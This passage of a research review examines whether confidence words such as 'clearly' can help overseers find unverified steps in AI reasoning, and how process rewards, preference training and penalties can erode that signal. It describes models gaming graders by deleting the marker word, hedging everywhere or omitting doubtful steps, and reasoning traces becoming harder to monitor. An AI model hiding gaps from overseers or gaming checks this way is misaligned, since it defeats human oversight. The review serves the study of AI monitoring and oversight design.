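| "n = 9k = 3 × 3k", so 3 divides n | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "clearly 12 divides n", on the way to showing that 6 does | No | Yes | No |
| "After careful examination of the constraints", there are no solutions for n ≥ 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

A reward based on the final conclusion is the same for all three steps. A reward based on truth singles out only the second. Only the last column separates the verified step from the other two, and it still needs a rule for steps so easy that nobody wants to see the argument.

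People can write such labels, but the work is slow and expensive. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) covers two cheaper sources of step labels: continuing the reasoning many times from a given step and recording how often it reaches the right answer, or using a language model's next-token probabilities to judge whether the step is correct. Either method could easily mark the "careful examination" step as correct, because its conclusion is true. A verifier that reads each step and looks for the argument would be closer to what is needed, and *ScalePRM* (2025) trains on labels from a verifier that does not know the right answer. A model's own certainty is a poor substitute for a check. *ScalePRM* reports that when another method rewarded certainty directly, accuracy collapsed after 150 training updates as the model learned to give confidently wrong answers.

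*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier to predict which proof steps are correct, using labels grounded in Lean. For a proof with an error, the main part of the reward is the share of correct steps the verifier identifies multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it identifies. Suppose a proof has eight correct steps and two incorrect ones. Calling every step correct scores 1 × 0 = 0, and calling every step incorrect scores 0 × 1 = 0. Identifying six of the correct steps and one of the incorrect ones scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Developers could use the same formula, with labels for verified and unverified steps, to train the model that writes the proof. That model would then score zero if it flagged every step as unverified or flagged none.

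A scoring rule could also work. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) proposes that models write their reasoning steps as claims with probabilities attached, and that proper scoring rules set the reward. For unverified steps, this would reopen the loophole that Damani and colleagues closed, because a model could verify nothing, say so at every step and avoid any penalty. The reward would therefore also have to favour verified steps, but a model could then fill its reasoning with steps that are easy to verify and achieve nothing. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports this behaviour under a reward for steps that are faithful to a source text, and counters it with a penalty for sentences that add no information.

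Rewarding verification may matter more than rewarding honest labels, because it leaves fewer gaps in the reasoning for confidence words to mark. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a model trained only on final answers solved 91 per cent of a set of logic problems, but a GPT model judged its reasoning sound in only 22 per cent of cases. With a reward for steps that passed a formal check, those figures rose to 93 and 76 per cent. On harder problems than those in training, soundness rose from 12 to 56 per cent.

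### Asking models to flag what they cannot prove

The simplest option is to tell a model to flag any step it cannot prove. This needs no labels or training, but such instructions have had modest effects. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank only from 37 to 34 points. Prompts also did little for the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested. *UNCLE* (2025) instructed models to "express uncertainty for any aspect you are unsure about". In long answers, GPT-4 did so for about 6 per cent of the things it did not know, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about 1 per cent.

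The instructions for the Open Proof Corpus came closest to asking models to flag unproved steps, but most of its models almost never reported that they could not solve a problem. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

The few flags that an instruction produces can still be useful. In one of Guo and colleagues' comparisons, an untrained model instructed to use the marker did so in about a third of its responses, and 96 per cent of those were wrong, compared with 73 per cent of all its responses. Some of that difference may come from responses that never reached an answer, which were common before training. More than half of the wrong responses also lacked the marker, so its absence was only weak evidence that a response was right.

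An overseer could ask the model to label every step "proved here", "known result" or "not checked", so that readers don't have to guess what an unmarked step means. They could then test the labels on a small sample. Suppose a model labels 160 steps "proved here" and 40 "not checked". The overseer examines 20 of each and finds that 2 of the "proved here" steps and 8 of the "not checked" steps have a gap that a reader could not easily fill. The "not checked" steps are four times as likely to have such a gap, so they are the best place to start checking. But the sample also suggests that each group has about 16 steps with gaps, so about half of these steps are labeled "proved here".

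## Can training on confidence words weaken oversight?

Training a model not to use a confidence word can remove the word while leaving the steps it marked unverified. No published study appears to have tried this with "clearly", but researchers have suppressed hedges and words such as "wait". In one set of experiments, models could still check their work without the words, but in others, suppressing them reduced both doubt and accuracy. If an overseer uses confidence words only to choose which steps to check, the model is under less pressure to drop them, though still under some.

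### Three ways to avoid a penalty

Suppose a developer trains a model with a grader that takes off a point whenever "clearly" stands in for a missing argument. The model can avoid the penalty by writing out the argument, by deleting the word and asserting the step plainly, or by hedging this step and every other one. Only the first supplies what was missing. Deleting the word is the easiest, because it takes no mathematics and works even when the claim is false.

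Reinforcement learning favours whichever high-scoring behaviour the model already produces most often. Suppose that, at one gap in its reasoning, a model writes "clearly" in 60 of 100 traces, asserts the step plainly in 38 and gives the argument in two. If training penalises only "clearly" until the model stops writing it, and the other two responses stay in the same proportion, the model will assert the step plainly 95 per cent of the time.

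In the earlier example of a trace with 100 steps, "clearly" appeared in 20 steps and four of the ten gaps. After training, it might appear in only five steps, one of them a gap:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the trace | 10 | 10 |
| Steps with "clearly" | 20 | 5 |
| Gaps among those steps | 4 | 1 |
| Precision | 20% | 20% |
| Share of all gaps that carry the word | 40% | 10% |
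| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Gaps found in 20 checks, marked steps first | 4 | about 2.4 |

Checking the marked steps first would now be little better than checking 20 steps at random, which finds two gaps on average. A developer who tracked only precision would miss this because precision would be unchanged, and one who counted uses of "clearly" would think the reasoning had improved.

Removing confidence words would not make readers more suspicious. In the trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on plain statements such as "The answer is (A)" nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on statements with certainty words.

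If the grader can recognise gaps, the penalty does not need to depend on the word "clearly". Under QED-Nano's grading prompt, for instance, any skipped step lowers the score, so deleting "clearly" does not raise the score if the grader notices the gap. A grader that cannot recognise gaps would have to penalise all 20 uses of "clearly", including the 16 harmless ones, and would still penalise a model that supplied the missing argument but kept the word.

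Length penalties would weaken oversight further, because a model can shorten its reasoning by asserting a step instead of arguing for it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect reasoning traces to become harder to monitor.

Hedging everywhere is a familiar problem in training models to describe images. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a judge model compares each caption with a reference caption, checks the differences against the image and counts the errors. A model could reduce its error count by writing "possibly" or "A or B". The judge's instructions therefore treat a hedge as an error when the image is clear, and the researchers also multiply the reward by

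exp(−c × max(0, n − f)),

where n is the number of vague phrases, f is a free allowance that depends on the caption's length, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If c were 0.1, a caption with eight vague phrases and an allowance of three would keep 61 per cent of its reward. A model could avoid this penalty by guessing instead of hedging, but wrong guesses would raise its error count.

Models can also avoid penalties by saying less. When the judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* gave each caption a single overall score, training reduced false claims, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. A model that writes proofs could similarly skip a doubtful step, leaving an overseer no sentence to check.

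### Preference training works against hedges

The reward models described earlier are usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Training a language model on the reward models' scores, known as preference training, can unintentionally make it hedge less.

*Relying on the Unreliable* found that the original versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than certainty words, while the versions trained on human preferences used more certainty words than hedges. One publicly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with certainty words 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected responses and 4.47 per cent of the preferred ones. Certainty words were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95 against 2.72 per cent), so people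 disliked hedges but did not favour certainty words. Later tests found a similar pattern in automated graders.

The difference in the human data is only about half a percentage point, but a reward model can apply the penalty to every hedged response during training. If a developer also penalised "clearly", plain assertion would be the safest style for every step, verified or not, and an overseer could no longer use confidence words to spot the unverified ones.

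Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models prefer high numerical confidence ratings even on responses that people had rejected. They also found that models' confidence ratings were spread across the scale before preference training and mostly near the top afterwards.

Leng and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to retrain the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other was to keep the reward model but change the reward to

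r = q + 2(q − a)(s − 0.5),

where q is the score of the response without its confidence rating, a is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1:

| Score of the response (q) | Reward if it states 0.1 | Reward if it states 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

High confidence raises the reward only when the response is better than average. Both remedies improved calibration over ordinary preference training, with similar or better accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, retraining the reward model reduced the average gap between one model's confidence and its accuracy by 6.4 percentage points.

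Like a flat penalty, these remedies train the model on its stated confidence, but they reward confidence that matches quality instead of pushing confidence in one direction regardless of quality. They still depend on the reward model's accuracy. If the reward model gives an above-average score to a polished proof with a gap, the model will learn to be confident about that proof.

Fein and colleagues got a similar result by removing the hedging direction from reward models' hidden states. Each model then scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and scored hedged answers higher on the other questions.

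Benchmarks add to the pressure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Under the 1-or-0 scoring described earlier, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. They want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks rather than add new tests. Under 1-or-0 scoring, "probably 28" would usually score as much as "28", so the scoring discourages declining to answer more than it discourages hedging.

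### Checking without the usual words

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested what happens when a model cannot use its usual words of reflection. They listed 35 entries, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe", and made it impossible for two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 to write them. These are the shares of questions that the models answered correctly on one attempt:

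| Questions | 1.5B model, normal | 1.5B model, words blocked | 7B model, normal | 7B model, words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 28.0% | 28.5% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| Academic subjects | 7.7% | 8.9% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.1% | 10.1% | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| School mathematics | 78.6% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 89.5% |

Accuracy rose in five of the eight comparisons and fell in the other three, which were all in mathematics. On all four question sets, blocking the reflective words increased the share of questions that the larger model solved at least once in sixteen attempts. Blocking random words, or ordinary words of similar frequency, generally gave worse results than blocking the reflective ones.

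The models could still check their work with the words blocked. In one response, a model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and revised its solution. Yu and colleagues had another language model classify the responses. On school mathematics, almost none of the larger model's responses lost their checks when the words were blocked.

Telling the larger model to avoid the words, by contrast, removed all checks from many of its responses to the same problems. Yet on the academic questions, this instruction sometimes made "wait" more common. A model can therefore keep checking its work after the words disappear, and the presence of the words doesn't necessarily show how much it checks.

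The list of blocked words included "I", "we", "let" and "test" but no certainty words, so the experiment was not specifically about confidence. It also blocked the words while the models were writing, instead of training the models to avoid them.

The improvement in accuracy may come partly from a limit on response length. Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, and the 7B model solved 21.6 per cent of the competition problems. When Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) allowed the same model 38,912 tokens in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, it solved 54.8 per cent of the same problems. The shorter limit probably cut off many traces before they reached an answer, so anything that made the reasoning more concise could have raised the score.

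### Training away doubt can reduce accuracy

Kim and colleagues ran what seems to be the closest test of a penalty on confidence words during training. They penalised the 7B model for every use of ten words, including "wait", "perhaps", "might" and "check", even when its final answer was correct. The model's traces became shorter and its accuracy fell.

Their main experiments used self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as the solution. A copy that had seen the solution used the ten doubt words a total of about nine times per trace, compared with 183 times for one that had not. The researchers then trained the 7B model on 800 traces of each kind, all with right answers. Training on the traces written without the solution lowered its accuracy on competition problems from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent, while training on those written with the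 solution lowered it to 20.2 per cent. The traces written with the solution were also about a sixth as long, so the lack of working may have contributed to the drop as well as the lack of doubt.

Asking the informed copy to include as much uncertainty as possible increased its doubt words to about 31 per trace, but training the other model on its output still reduced accuracy. The copy already had the answer, so its added doubts may not have helped the other model learn when to reconsider a step.

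The same team removed expressions of doubt more directly in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They told models to solve problems without expressing doubt, then trained each model on 800 of its own right answers. After training, the strongest model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 13 of 30 competition problems, down from 24. Blocking nine doubt words without training reduced scores by about 10 per cent, and the models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways.

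Doubt can help a model even when it is usually misplaced. In this second study, a language model classified only about a quarter of the doubts raised without a visible error as concerning reasoning that had gone wrong. A grader that penalised needless doubt would therefore penalise the other three-quarters. Yet when the researchers cut off failed traces and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", the models recovered the right answer in around 15 per cent of cases, more often than when they continued from the same point without the phrase.

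Suppressing doubt does not always reduce accuracy. On chemistry questions of only six main types, self-distillation shortened the reasoning traces and improved performance. Kim and colleagues suggest that expressions of doubt matter more when a model has to solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems.

Self-distillation also reduced the 7B model's internal uncertainty, with the average entropy of its next-token probabilities falling from 0.378 to 0.248. The reasoning training described earlier had made models sound less sure without a similar fall in their measured confidence. Here, the model sounded more sure while its accuracy fell. An overseer who turned to internal confidence because the words had disappeared could therefore also be misled.

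None of these experiments tested certainty words. When Kim and colleagues used a language model to count expressions of uncertainty, they told it not to count "clearly". "Wait" can lead a model to reconsider a step, but "clearly" has no such obvious use. Removing it would probably not reduce accuracy, so a developer would not learn from test scores that a useful sign had gone.

### Choosing what to check without rewarding the words

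In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that penalising the content of a reasoning trace can remove the sign of a fault without fixing the fault. The usual response is to monitor the trace without rewarding or penalising it. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi states the rule that developers should train on the outcome and never on the signals they use to detect misbehaviour.

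For confidence words, this means using "clearly" to choose which steps to check, then basing the reward on whether those steps include the argument they need. In the 100-step example, the model would no longer be penalized for the 16 harmless uses of the word, and it could avoid the penalty for a missing argument by writing the argument out, even if it kept the word.

But the choice of steps also creates pressure. If the overseer checks only the 20 marked steps, the model loses a point for every gap with "clearly" and for no others. It can still avoid the penalty by deleting the word, even though the grader ignores it.

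Checking some unmarked steps too, and making gaps there cost more, would remove this incentive. The overseer could divide 20 checks like this:

| | Steps with "clearly" | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 20 | 80 |
| Chance of a check | 50% | 12.5% |
| Average number of checks | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty for a gap the overseer finds | 2 points | 8 points |
| Average penalty for each gap | 1 point | 1 point |

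Deleting "clearly" would then leave the average penalty unchanged, while filling the gap would remove the penalty. The overseer would find 2.75 gaps on average, compared with four if it checked only the marked steps and two if it checked at random. The overseer would still get some benefit from the word without giving the model a reason to drop it.

This works only if the checks are equally strict for both kinds of step. A grader that checks steps called "clear" more strictly would find more gaps in them and bring the incentive back. Deleting the certainty words before grading would prevent this.

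### When checked outputs become training data

The separation can also fail later. Developers often keep outputs that pass a check and use them to train the next model. Suppose an overseer treats the 100 steps as separate training examples, checks 20 of them and discards every gap that turns up. The effect depends on which 20 the overseer checks:

| | Before any checks | After checking the 20 steps with "clearly" | After checking 20 random steps (average) |
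|---|---|---|---|
| Examples left | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Gaps left | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Share of "clearly" steps that are gaps | 20% | 0% | 17% |
| Share of other steps that are gaps | 7.5% | 7.5% | 6% |

Checking the steps marked "clearly" produces better training data than random checks, leaving six gaps instead of eight. But a model that learned to imitate that data exactly would leave gaps only in steps without the word. An overseer who kept checking the marked steps would find none, even though nobody had penalised the word. Repairing the four gaps instead of discarding them would also stop "clearly" from signalling gaps. Random checks preserve the difference in how often marked and unmarked steps contain gaps.

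A real model would not imitate its training data exactly, but the two studies by Kim, Luo and colleagues suggest that a small number of traces may change how a model expresses doubt, since 800 were enough. The effect can also build up. In most of the self-distillation experiments, the copy that taught the model stayed fixed. When Kim and colleagues let the copy change slowly along with the model, the traces became even shorter and accuracy fell further. They interpret this as a feedback loop in which the model learns from increasingly confident text and produces more of it.

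An overseer could avoid this by keeping two separate sets of outputs. They would choose the first set with the help of confidence words and use it only to find and correct errors for users. They would choose the second set at random and use it for training. The overseer would have to keep corrected outputs from the first set out of later training, even though they might be some of the best examples available.

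### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Developers can affect reasoning traces without intending to. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* warns that training only on final outputs may also change the wording of the reasoning. So a penalty on "clearly" in finished proofs could make the word rarer in the reasoning traces too.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of reasoning traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. The wording of the traces could therefore have influenced the reward, though the exposure does not prove that it did.

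OpenAI accidentally let graders see reasoning traces in some training runs, and found no clear sign that the traces had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* accepts that this evidence rules out a huge effect, but argues that OpenAI's tests could have missed a weaker one that still did serious damage. *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* reports that earlier findings are inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor.

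A developer can test whether a word is still a useful sign of gaps by checking randomly chosen steps before and after training. In 300 steps from traces like the original example, about 30 would be gaps, and about 12 of those would contain "clearly". If the model had learned to delete the word, as in the first table of this section, only about three of the gaps would contain it.
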